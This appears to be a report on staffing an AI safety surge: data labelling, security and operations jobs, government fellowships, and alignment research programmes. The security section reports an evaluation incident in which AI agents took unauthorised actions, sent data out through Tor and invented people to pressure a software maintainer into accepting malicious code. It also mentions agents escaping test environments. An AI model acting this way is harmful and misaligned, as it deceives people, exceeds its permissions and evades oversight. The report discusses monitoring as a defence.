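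A small, careful set of human labels can be enough when software labels the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes software that learns from a few labelled examples and then labels the others, using patterns in a model's internal activity. People preferred the resulting model in 76.2% of comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels, about 100 times as many as the software learned from. The human comparison was small, and results might differ on other tasks. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) likewise combines a small set of human labels with a larger set from AI, whose preferences may differ from people's. In the earlier example, if people labelled only 500 of the 10,000 answers, three times each, the work would take 100 hours instead of 2,000, and four people could do it in a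 week.

Employers have also shifted away from generalists. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, xAI dismissed about 500 people in September 2025, telling them that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, and promised to increase its specialist team tenfold. Business Insider reports that Scale AI, a training-data supplier, also cut a team of generalists that autumn. xAI's promised growth is weaker evidence than the dismissals, because the company later paused specialist hiring, according to Miller (2026) in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*.

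Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many general labellers AI has replaced. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that OpenAI described its InstructGPT contractors in detail but gave no further information about labellers for GPT-4 and later work. Human work has not disappeared. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, attribute suppliers' growth to demand for people such as lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who can grade AI answers.

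Some specialist work is also losing value. In the HealthBench study, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, answers from OpenAI's newest models also scored higher than physicians' own. On a new set of clinical tasks, GPT-5.4 later beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. Having doctors write example answers to ordinary medical questions may therefore add little now. Doctors are more useful for deciding what a good answer must contain, judging cases unlike those in existing tests, and checking a sample of the AI's marks.

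A surge team might not need to train many labellers itself. Mercor alone has tens of thousands of contractors, including professionals who can write rubrics. The team could hire some of them to work on material it can safely share, and keep its own volunteers for confidential conversations and dangerous subjects.

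## Engineering, security and operations work

Even a week of labelling by eighty people creates a lot of other work, such as opening accounts, signing contracts, paying everyone and storing each label with the right version of the guide. People in banks, hospitals and software companies do similar jobs every day, so their experience transfers more directly here than anywhere else in AI safety. The table gives a rough idea of what they would still have to learn for each of ten jobs.

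| Job | What an experienced newcomer can already do | What they must learn on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Test infrastructure | Run thousands of jobs and restart the ones that fail | Which failures come from the model and which from the test |
| Computing clusters | Share out machines and keep them running | Which experiments can wait and which can't |
| Data pipelines | Move and clean large amounts of data | Which test questions must stay out of the training data |
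| Access control | Give people only the access their work requires | Where the model's weights are and who needs them |
| Logging | Record what a system does and make the records searchable | What a model's transcript contains and who may read it |
| Incident response | Contain a break-in and find its cause | What a model under test has permission to do |
| Finance | Run payroll and budgets | How quickly an experiment can use up its computing budget |
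| Legal work | Draft contracts and confidentiality terms | What outside testers may see, keep and publish |
| Recruitment | Find candidates and run a hiring process | Which skills each job needs and who can judge them |
| Project management | Track deadlines and chase late work | Which results other people are waiting for |

AISI's July 2026 hacking evaluation, in which AI agents acted against real people, shows how security work on AI systems draws on both ordinary security skills and knowledge of how AI agents behave. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent had invented several people and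 used them to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. A security analyst from a bank could probably have spotted the traffic and isolated the machines on their first day. But they might have spent hours looking for an intruder before suspecting the agents, because software at a bank doesn't usually try to deceive people.

The alert came from general monitoring, since AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond what the testers intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* compares this with failures at OpenAI, whose agents found a way out of their test environment, and at Anthropic and Meta, which accidentally connected tests to the internet. The founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the magazine that the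 common failure was a lack of monitoring. Network and security engineers from other industries know how to build monitoring, so a surge team could give them this work early.

### Self-contained tools and production code

An experienced engineer can start quickly on a self-contained tool, such as a program that lists every internet address a test machine has contacted. The engineer can build and test it using only made-up logs, and a failure would set the team back only an afternoon.

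The code that serves a frontier developer's model to its users is much harder to change safely. Suppose the engineer adds a filter that blocks questions about making a toxic gas. It passes the engineer's tests, which contain only dangerous requests, but after release it also blocks people who ask which cleaning products they shouldn't mix, and it delays every answer by half a second. Someone who knew the product would have tested for both problems. Changes to training are harder still, because the side effects appear only after the developer has trained the model, and may be in a subject nobody thought to check.

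METR's contractors were many times slower than its maintainers at working on METR's own code, and a frontier developer's code is presumably larger and harder to learn. This is one reason for developers to fill urgent posts from inside, as Anthropic did when it moved its own staff to safety work. Outsiders may not hear about some of the other posts, because employers often don't advertise senior roles publicly, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025).

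An outside engineer may help most by taking over an insider's simpler work. If an AI developer moves an engineer who knows its production code to safeguards, someone else has to look after the dashboards, test machines and storage systems that engineer maintained. A newcomer can learn to do this in days, while the previous owner is still around to answer questions.

### Operations jobs with and without knowledge of the field

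In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek calls finance and legal jobs "hard ops", which organisations can usually fill from outside the field. A hospital accountant, for example, could run a safety organisation's payroll without knowing how anyone trains a model. Programme management and talent management are "soft ops", which usually require someone who already knows the field. A programme manager who has to decide which research team gets the last free computers needs to know what each team's results are for.

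In an organisation of eight people, the person who does the accounts probably also answers the shared mailbox and organises the workshop, so nearly every operations job requires some knowledge of AI safety. A large organisation can hire an accountant who only does accounts. A surge that creates many tiny teams would therefore need more people who know the field than one that adds staff to a few large organisations.

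Some jobs can also be split so that a newcomer does only part of the work. An outside recruiter can advertise posts, schedule interviews and check references, while a researcher spends 20 minutes on each finalist. An outside project manager can track who must deliver what to whom, as long as somebody else decides what to drop when two deadlines clash.

It is uncertain how much knowledge of the field these jobs require. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 people who run AI safety organisations. Several thought that a short course or fellowship could give a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background for jobs outside technical research. BlueDot, which runs such courses, spoke to hiring managers at more than ten organisations and found that they wanted people who could work independently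 and cared about the risks, but didn't insist on years in AI safety. BlueDot benefits if people believe this, but its introductory course takes only 30 hours, or about four working days. A programme manager could easily fit that in during a surge, although a course can't teach them which colleagues to trust on which questions.

### How good the evidence of a shortage is

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counts the skills listed in adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Of 645 adverts from leading AI companies, 48.7% listed information security, compared with 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. Across all employers, 19.2% of adverts listed operations skills, but the true share may be 15% because the board used to count strategy jobs in the same category. Finance and legal skills each appeared in only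 1.2% of adverts.

Adverts show which skills employers want, but not whether those skills are hard to find. An organisation that advertises ten security jobs and fills them all within a week has no shortage. Low numbers can also be misleading, because a large company may need only a few lawyers, and employers fill many jobs privately without posting them on the job board.

The evidence that posts are hard to fill comes mostly from people who hire. In Barnes's survey, chief of staff was among the hardest roles to fill. Zurek drew on five interviews with senior operations professionals, unpublished data and other people's articles, including one based on interviews by MATS, a training programme for researchers. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the organisation's expectations. Senior operations staff seem especially scarce because experienced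 candidates often don't share the organisation's aims, and those who do are often junior.

Zurek acknowledges three weaknesses in this evidence: much of it is anecdotal, most of it came from a few people and organisations, and Zurek had been in the field for only four months. The requirements may also be part of the problem. In reply to one reader, Zurek said that people with experience of building up a field exist elsewhere, but that employers have no obvious group to approach. Another reader objected that environmental, labour and other movements have tens of thousands of organisers, so AI safety groups may be looking in the wrong places. A surge organiser could test this cheaply by asking a large charity or union to lend ten experienced organisers for a month.

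The evidence for a shortage of security staff is stronger than for a shortage of generalists, because the job adverts and the employers' accounts agree and few programmes train people for security work. But Zurek wasn't sure how long demand would last once AI models became good at hacking.

### How long security testers keep their advantage

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared ten professionals with AI agents on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses before criminals do. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers scored every weakness for how hard it was to find and exploit, then added between 1 point (for information only) and 8 points (critical) for its severity.

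The best professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS, a system the researchers built in which one AI supervisor directs many helpers, came second with 95.2, and the next professional scored 90.0. ARTEMIS reported 11 weaknesses, nine of them real. Another version using different models scored 53.2 and still beat five of the ten professionals. Existing agents did worse. OpenAI's Codex beat only two professionals, and Claude Code refused to take part.

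The researchers emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version scored 53.2. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

ARTEMIS struggled with anything it had to do by clicking on a screen. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of a Windows machine through its web page, but ARTEMIS missed it. It also reported successful logins when the server had sent it back to the login page. But it broke into an old server that the people had given up on because their browsers refused to load the page. When given hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It mostly lacked knowledge of where to look, which an experienced person could supply.

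Extra people were useful on that network even if they weren't the best. Together, the ten found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two of them noticed. But the comparison has limits. A normal penetration test takes a week or two, the university's IT staff allowed some actions they would usually have blocked, ten people are too few for a reliable ranking, and the models date from 2025.

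Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that at a hacking competition in November 2025, the best all-human team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with AI solved 32. The best teams with AI were three to four times faster. In the 2026 edition of another competition from the same organiser, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents.

Models then improved quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. In May, it reported that a later version had succeeded in 6 of 10. Those networks were small and undefended. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a better-protected network, where AISI had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2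 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or roughly $11 an hour.

The models had their safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the test didn't compare AI with human attackers, so it can't show that AI outperforms the best professionals. But an agent can start work without a contract or office space, and few outside volunteers are likely to match one that can hack such a network repeatedly.

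A review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 gives a more pessimistic account of agents, reporting that they often lose track of passwords and routes between stages of an attack (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). The newest models have evidently overcome much of this problem, at least in AISI's simulation. The review's safety advice is still useful: the model that carries out an action shouldn't decide whether it worked, and testers should measure whether every changed file and permission has returned to its original state. A newcomer with security experience could make both checks.

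Defenders probably have longer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from an NCSC technology chief that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, but a defender's agent can cause an incident itself, for example by disconnecting the payroll system. AI also creates work for defenders by finding so many weaknesses. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. A surge team should therefore have its outside security staff check and repair what agents find, and shouldn't expect them to find much more by hand.

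### One engineer's first fortnight

An engineer who has spent ten years running servers for an online shop might join a team that tests models for hacking ability. Their job could be to build a monitor that tracks an evaluation's internet connections as it runs, which is one of the things AISI lacked.

On the first morning, the engineer gets a page of rules listing the machines they may use, the actions they must not take and the person to call if something goes wrong. Their account has few permissions. Lin and colleagues similarly gave each of their professionals a student-level account and a machine that recorded their work. The engineer can't open the model's weights, users' conversations or the private test questions, and doesn't need any of them. In the afternoon, an experienced evaluator spends two hours going through an old run with them, explaining which actions are normal, such as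 downloading a programming tool, and which are not, such as uploading a file to a stranger.

On days two and three, the engineer writes a first version of the monitor, perhaps with an AI coding tool, using made-up logs. A colleague then hides ten fake incidents in a new log, including a connection to Tor. The monitor finds eight but misses two uploads to a file-sharing site, and the engineer fixes the problem the same day.

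On days four and five, the engineer starts adding the monitor to the team's shared code. Each change is small enough to read in 15 minutes and comes with a note on what it does, how the engineer tested it and how to undo it. Whoever maintains that part of the code reviews every change, and a member of the security staff must also approve any change to the network's rules. Nobody approves their own work, and the same applies to code that an AI agent wrote.

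On day six, the engineer gets permission to read logs from finished runs. Suppose the logs record 10,000 connections a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. At three minutes each, checking 100 false alarms would take five hours a day. The evaluator helps list the sites the test is supposed to use, which cuts the rate to 0.1%, or half an hour of checking a day.

On days seven and eight, the monitor runs on a live evaluation with someone supervising it throughout, but it can only raise alarms. Computer science students did this supervising job on the university network after IT staff trained them, so another newcomer could do it. On day nine, the team practises the three ways of stopping a run that Lin and colleagues had ready: ending the agent's program, shutting down its machine and cutting its network connection. The engineer finds that the first method leaves one of the agent's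 helper programs running, and fixes this after another review.

By day ten, the engineer has taken about six and a half hours of the evaluator's time, two on the first day and half an hour on each of the other nine. Reviewers have spent another two hours on eight changes, at 15 minutes each. The head of security now decides whether the monitor may cut connections by itself, since a mistake could ruin a week-long run. The engineer's permission to read the logs expires that evening unless somebody renews it. Before then, another newcomer tries to install the monitor from the engineer's written instructions while the engineer watches where they get stuck.

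## Policy drafting and technical posts in government

The lawyers and former civil servants among the hundred volunteers would probably expect to work on policy. Drafting an incident-reporting rule seems to suit newcomers because it scored only 3 out of 10 earlier, but that score leaves out the work of finding out what the rule should cover, getting a government to adopt it and making it work.

### The steps of policy work

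Suppose a government wants AI developers to tell it promptly when an agent gets out of a test environment, as happened at OpenAI. It first needs to establish facts such as how often this happens and how soon developers notice. A technologist could do much of this within two weeks by reading published incident reports and talking to the engineers involved. Meanwhile, a lawyer new to AI could find out which companies the law already requires to report break-ins.

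Next, someone compares the options, such as whether developers must report every alarm or only confirmed escapes, and whether they have a day or a week to do it. A technologist can work out what each option would mean in practice. For example, if a developer's monitors raise 300 alarms a month and three are real, a developer required to report every alarm would send the government 297 false ones a month. An official can say whether the agency has staff to read them. A minister, or someone else accountable for the decision, makes the final choice.

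A lawyer can draft the deadlines, penalties and rights of appeal in a few days, because these are much the same in AI rules as in rules about aircraft or medicines. The definitions are harder. For example, a rule about models "available to the public" would miss an escape by a model that only the developer's staff use. A technologist should test each definition against past incidents to see which incidents it misses.

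The draft then goes to consultation, where companies, researchers and other agencies comment on it. Newcomers can sort several hundred responses, and a technologist can assess a company's claim that it can't keep the logs the rule requires. But only an experienced official is likely to notice that an agency with the power to block the rule hasn't replied.

Getting the rule adopted requires knowing who has to agree, in what order and by when. An official who is new to AI but has worked in the same ministry for years may already know this. A technologist almost certainly doesn't, and a lawyer from private practice may not either.

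Once the rule is in force, the government needs a secure way to receive reports and people who can tell serious reports from trivial ones. Engineers could build the reporting system in a few weeks. The technologists who studied past incidents could train the staff who read the reports and later inspect developers' logs.

A 60-day wait is long enough to establish facts, compare options and write a draft. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, but an agency that already has the power to issue guidance might be able to issue it.

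### Working beside an experienced official

Hiring managers told MATS Research that much of what people need to know about institutions, timing and relationships is tacit and learned by working in government. This counts against the common view that policy drafting suits newcomers, although MATS Research held fewer interviews about policy jobs than about technical ones.

One reply is that a technologist who works beside an experienced official doesn't need this knowledge. For example, the official might know that a committee will decide on Thursday what to ask at a hearing, and that its chair worries about the cost to small companies. The technologist can then write a useful two-page memo by Wednesday on what a monitoring system costs, which neither of them could have done alone in that time.

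TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes a programme that places technologists with members and committees of the United States Congress. Fellows first spend three weeks meeting experts in technology policy and learning how a bill moves, what each committee controls and how to write a memo. They then spend about three weeks finding an office. After that, many of them read bills, meet people with a stake in them and advise the permanent staff. Some have helped organise hearings or written letters demanding information for an investigation.

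So a technologist can be advising a congressional office about six weeks after arriving, which supports the reply on providing facts and options, but not on getting them adopted. TechCongress warns that fellows rarely get a law passed, and it judges their success largely by what they learn and whether they know what they want to do next. That is sensible for a training programme, but a surge organiser would also want to know whether the fellow improved the office's decisions, which the published results don't measure.

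The Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in AI and other new technologies, also accepts people without policy experience, and host organisations direct the fellows' work. More than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). This is good evidence that employers want fellows after six months or a year, but weaker evidence about their first two months. Horizon also chose them carefully and trained them before they started.

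Horizon trains newcomers, but it evidently doubted that it could prepare them in time for urgent work. In July 2026 it was recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to help federal offices with the security problems that new models raise. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, explains that the fellowship was meant for people with relevant experience who could contribute from their first day. Horizon preferred applicants with a security clearance and encouraged people who had worked in government to apply, though it didn't require government experience and some of the fellows would be mainly technical. It offered established professionals $170,000 to $200,000 or more, compared with $130,000 for an ordinary fellow.

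Pairing also takes up officials' time. An official who gives each of four technologists an hour a day spends half of an eight-hour day on them. Assigning two technologists to each official might therefore achieve more than assigning four.

The alternative is to teach officials about technology. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* ran on Friday afternoons from 20 March to 1 May 2026, for congressional staff who draft laws or oversee programmes. Its seven sessions of two and a half hours total 17.5 hours, which a surge team could fit into one week. That is too short to train an engineer, but an official who has learned what a log contains can ask a technologist a precise question and won't need one at every meeting.

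On this evidence, a lawyer new to AI is better suited to drafting than a technologist new to government. The technologist is more useful for establishing facts, testing definitions and building whatever the rule requires.

### Routes into government

Most existing routes into government are too slow for a surge that nobody has prepared for. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that days matter in a crisis, while federal hiring typically takes months.

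TechCongress closed applications for its January 2027 class on 28 June 2026, according to its *Upskilling Government with Tech Talent*. Selection takes only eight to ten of the 27 weeks between the deadline and the start date. Orientation and placement take another six weeks, so an applicant would reach an office about 33 weeks after the deadline. For Horizon's 2027 class, the deadline was 30 August 2026 and most placements begin the following summer.

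The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the largest of these fellowships since 1973, for scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows for 2025–26, of whom 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress. Six of those in Congress belonged to a Rapid Response Cohort in AI. Wood (2025) reports that more than 230 people competed for the six places, so fewer than 3% got one. For 2026–27, AAAS renamed the group and moved it into the ordinary application, which opened on 1 September 2025 (Vanderbilt University, 2025), so it now has the same timetable as the rest of the programme.

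The government launched the much bigger US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, recruits and assesses candidates, but individual agencies have to hire and pay them. Applications closed on 2 February 2026. Agencies received the first lists of eligible candidates in March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026).

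By May, the programme had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the number rose to about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November. That was half of the programme's goal, but about twice the 250 people that the previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in over a year. One agency's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding for the delays, and another official said that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. The May figures matter most for a 60-day wait, because they show how few of the people hired had started three months after the deadline.

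| Route | Length | Recent intake | Time to first day | Preparation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 11 or 13 months | 15 or 16 in 2026 | About 27 weeks from the deadline | Three weeks' orientation, then three to find an office | Next class starts in January 2027 |
| Horizon Fellowship | 6 or 12 months; the longer term may be renewable | 35 in 2026 | 9 to 12 months from the deadline | Part-time remote course from January to March, then two months of matching | Running; most offers due by the end of November |
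| AAAS fellowships | One year | 148 in 2025–26 | About a year from the opening of applications | Orientation, then learning in the host office | Running, with staff assigned for 2026–27 |
| US Tech Force | Up to two years | About 500 by mid-November 2026 | At least three months for most | Technical training from partner companies | Hiring continuously |

These programmes have more former fellows than they admit in a year. TechCongress has placed 123 fellows, of whom 30 became full-time congressional staff. Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 before its 2026 class. The AAAS programme has over 4,000 alumni, though most are not AI specialists. In an emergency, a government would do better to call former fellows than to open applications.

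Two other routes don't fit the table. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme has placed experienced technologists in federal agencies since 2012, usually for a year that the agency can extend. Whether the programme will take another class is unclear. The agency that houses it closed 18F, a related team of government technologists, in March 2025. In Britain, a university or company can lend someone to a department on secondment, so the person keeps their old job and returns to it afterwards. The two employers agree on the length, pay and start date, so there is no annual deadline. However, someone has to negotiate each agreement, and there is no common training.

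The job may also have little to do with AI safety. LawAI notes that the Tech Force seems to focus more on modernising old government computer systems than on evaluating advanced models, although such evaluation would fit its aims. Five hundred engineers who know how to get equipment and security badges from a federal agency could still be valuable in an emergency, if their agencies were willing to lend them.

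### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

Britain hired a small group of researchers much faster in 2023. In April, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. The responsible department had one full-time researcher in the field when Hogarth arrived. By early September, about 11 weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, as research director. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, was helping plan its research before an international summit in November.

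The Taskforce reported that its researchers' combined experience in advanced AI rose from 50 years in September to 150 by the end of October. These totals don't show how many researchers it had, since 50 years could mean five people with ten years each or twenty-five with two, but the team grew quickly. The Taskforce also hired outside organisations, including the group that later became METR, so some of the work could start before it had staff of its own.

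Unlike an ordinary department, the Taskforce had the prime minister's support, its own budget, a chair who knew many AI researchers personally, and a deadline set by the summit. Its recruits were new to government but already knew AI, and they came mainly to do technical work. Civil servants could handle the contracts, the ministers and the other departments. The Taskforce is therefore a good precedent for putting a few experts into technical posts within three months, but it provides little evidence about placing a hundred newcomers or about policy drafting.

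The Taskforce also lasted beyond the summit in November 2023, when the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by the following May. In February 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute, the AISI whose hacking evaluations are mentioned earlier in this report. The original team was temporary and hired in a hurry, but it became one of the main government bodies that test AI models, probably in part because the government kept paying for it after the summit.

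### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about advanced models often work for the companies that a new rule would bind. About thirty companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, have agreed to support the Tech Force and can nominate their own employees. Those employees must resign or take unpaid leave, because federal law bars them from taking outside pay for government work. But many also hold shares or options that vest years later. An engineer who expects $500,000 in shares from an AI developer has a reason to prefer a weak reporting rule, even if the developer pays no salary in the meantime. LawAI expects that ethics offices will have to examine such cases one at a time, and their conclusions may change when the engineer moves to another project. These reviews would add delay in an emergency.

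TechCongress has its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the finances of partners and dependents. Such statements are only useful if somebody checks them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, read Senate fellows' disclosure forms from 1988 to 2016 and found that about 16% didn't identify who paid the fellow and about 17% didn't give the amount. Several fellows worked on issues directly connected with their employers. The Senate's ethics manual, which POGO quotes, forbids fellows to work on issues related to the interests of a company or industry that funds them. The House had no reporting requirement when POGO examined its rules, so it couldn't track who was paying its outside fellows.

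Charities that fund government posts can also have an agenda. Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico investigation which reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said this network was pushing Washington towards its own concerns about AI. Horizon received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

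Horizon can fairly answer that fellows and offices choose each other and that the office directs the work. A senator can also ignore a fellow's advice. But the funder still affects which fellows are available, and if most of them worry about the same AI risks, a busy office may hear little about the others. Groups with different views also try to reach the same staff. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, for example, is a six-week course that presents AI policy from a market-oriented point of view. An office can protect itself to some extent by taking advice from people with different funders and publishing who funds each of them.

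A further safeguard is to keep people with a stake in the result out of some steps of policy work. A developer's engineer can explain how its monitoring works and comment on a draft in public, as any company may, but someone without a stake should compare the options and recommend one. The government loses some useful expertise this way, but a rule that opponents can dismiss as the industry's own work may not survive long enough to help anyone.

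### Leaving just as they become useful

Fellows on short terms have less time to use what they learn. An early-career TechCongress fellow has about 48 weeks, of which orientation and placement take six. If the fellow then needed three months to become a net help to the office, about 29 weeks would remain. The same three months would take up half the time of a junior Horizon fellow on a six-month term, but only an eighth of a Tech Force engineer's two years. Three months is a guess, and an engineer building a reporting system would probably need less, but the comparison favours longer terms for anyone who has to learn how an institution works.

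Keeping temporary employees is hard because they often have to compete for permanent posts like any other applicant. LawAI proposes letting agencies hire former Tech Force members without an open competition for up to three years after they finish, as they can already do with Peace Corps volunteers. Members who went back to industry could then return to government quickly. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy.

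## How long career switchers take to contribute to alignment research

Estimates of how long a career switcher needs to become useful in alignment research range from a week to several years, partly because people mean different things by "useful". A machine-learning engineer might fix a broken experiment in the first week, finish a research project after four months, and need another year before being ready to choose their own research questions. It helps to treat the first useful task, the first completed project, and independent research as separate milestones.

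The first useful task is any work that a research team can use, such as rerunning an experiment. Completing it doesn't necessarily end the ramp-up time, because an expert may have spent longer explaining the task than they would have spent doing it. A completed project answers a research question in enough detail for others to check the answer, though an expert has often chosen the question. An independent researcher chooses the questions, designs the experiments and decides what to do next with only occasional advice. That requires research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and tell which results matter.

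### Six programmes for new researchers

Most newcomers to alignment research now enter through fellowships and courses, which also provide most of the figures on how long the switch takes. ARENA is a London course in the technical skills needed for safety research. SPAR matches part-time researchers with remote mentors, and at LASR Labs each team writes a paper. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes individual projects under a mentor, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes a similar but longer programme. Anthropic runs a fellowship with its own researchers as mentors.

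| Programme | Length | Entry requirements | Mentoring | Typical output | Later employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks, the first optional | Good Python, a coding test and an interview | Teaching assistants on call | Exercises and a one-week project | 6 of 26 had jobs to go to, all agreed before the course |
| SPAR | 3 months part-time | Mentors choose from the applicants | 2 to 10 hours of a mentor's time a week | A project, shown at a demo day | – |
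| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Machine-learning engineering and strong quantitative skills | One supervisor for each team of three or four | A submitted paper | 90% of alumni in AI safety or security |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then usually 6 to 12 months more | No safety experience, but several rounds of assessment | At least an hour a week with a mentor, plus a research manager | A project and a presentation | 80% of pre-2025 alumni in AI safety or security |
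| Astra | 5 months | Earlier exposure to AI safety, for at least one stream | Senior mentors and research managers | A research or engineering project | Over 80% of the first cohort full-time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Strong Python; no PhD, papers or machine-learning experience | Anthropic researchers | A paper or other public work | Over 35% joined Anthropic |

At LASR Labs, three or four people spend a week comparing possible projects and then 12 weeks working on one paper. Those 12 weeks add up to 36 to 48 weeks of one person's time, or most of a working year.

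A paper also doesn't show that its authors can work independently. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. In the MATS projects that Anthropic staff supervise, the mentor is also the main decision-maker at important points. MATS expects high autonomy only from fellows who continue into the extension, which more than 80% now do.

Some fellows don't publish, or take a while to. More than 65% of Anthropic's 200 or so fellows have published work from the programme, whereas over 80% of one earlier cohort produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The gap may be partly because some newer fellows have had little time to publish. Similarly, in a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, seven of the ten respondents from the seventh cohort had published something since the programme, compared with six of the 15 from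 the eighth.

### Who gets a place

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellows should finish a programme in 2026. That is about twice the number of full-time safety workers in 2025. The number of new people is smaller because some fellows attend more than one programme. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants in mid-2026 came from safety work or another fellowship.

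MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer programme and about 120, or roughly 5%, received offers. ARENA had 571 applications for the course that those 26 people finished. The field as a whole is easier to enter than these rates suggest, because one person may apply to several programmes and get into one. But applying takes time, and one applicant reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*).

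Even with 20 applicants for each place, programmes can't reliably tell who will do well. In three earlier MATS cohorts, fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. Programming ability may still matter, because mentors rated only people who had already passed the selection. These results suggest that a surge team should treat its first choice of researchers as provisional.

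### What the employment figures leave out

MATS's 80% is a poor estimate of the chance that its training turns a newcomer into a safety researcher, partly because it depends on who answers the survey. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covered the first four programmes. It had replies from 72 alumni (46%), and 78% of those were working on alignment, which is about 56 people out of 157. The true share was 36% if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. MATS's analysts call the 2025 survey an upper bound, because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

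Even a complete survey wouldn't show how much the training achieved, because programmes look for people who already want to do this work. Anthropic, for example, advertises for fellows who are excited to move into full-time safety research. Many participants also arrive with relevant experience. Twelve of the 26 people at ARENA held or were studying for doctorates, and the six with confirmed jobs would presumably have started those jobs without the course.

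To measure the effect of its training, a programme would need to know what similar people did without it. If, for example, 70% of the people MATS admits would have found safety work anyway and 80% find it after the programme, MATS has raised the share by 10 percentage points. Nobody knows how many would have found it anyway, but when MATS asked one early cohort what they might otherwise have done, 50% said independent research and 46% independent study (they could choose more than one answer). Following the roughly 63 people on the waiting list in summer 2026 would give a fairer comparison, because some of them narrowly missed a place.

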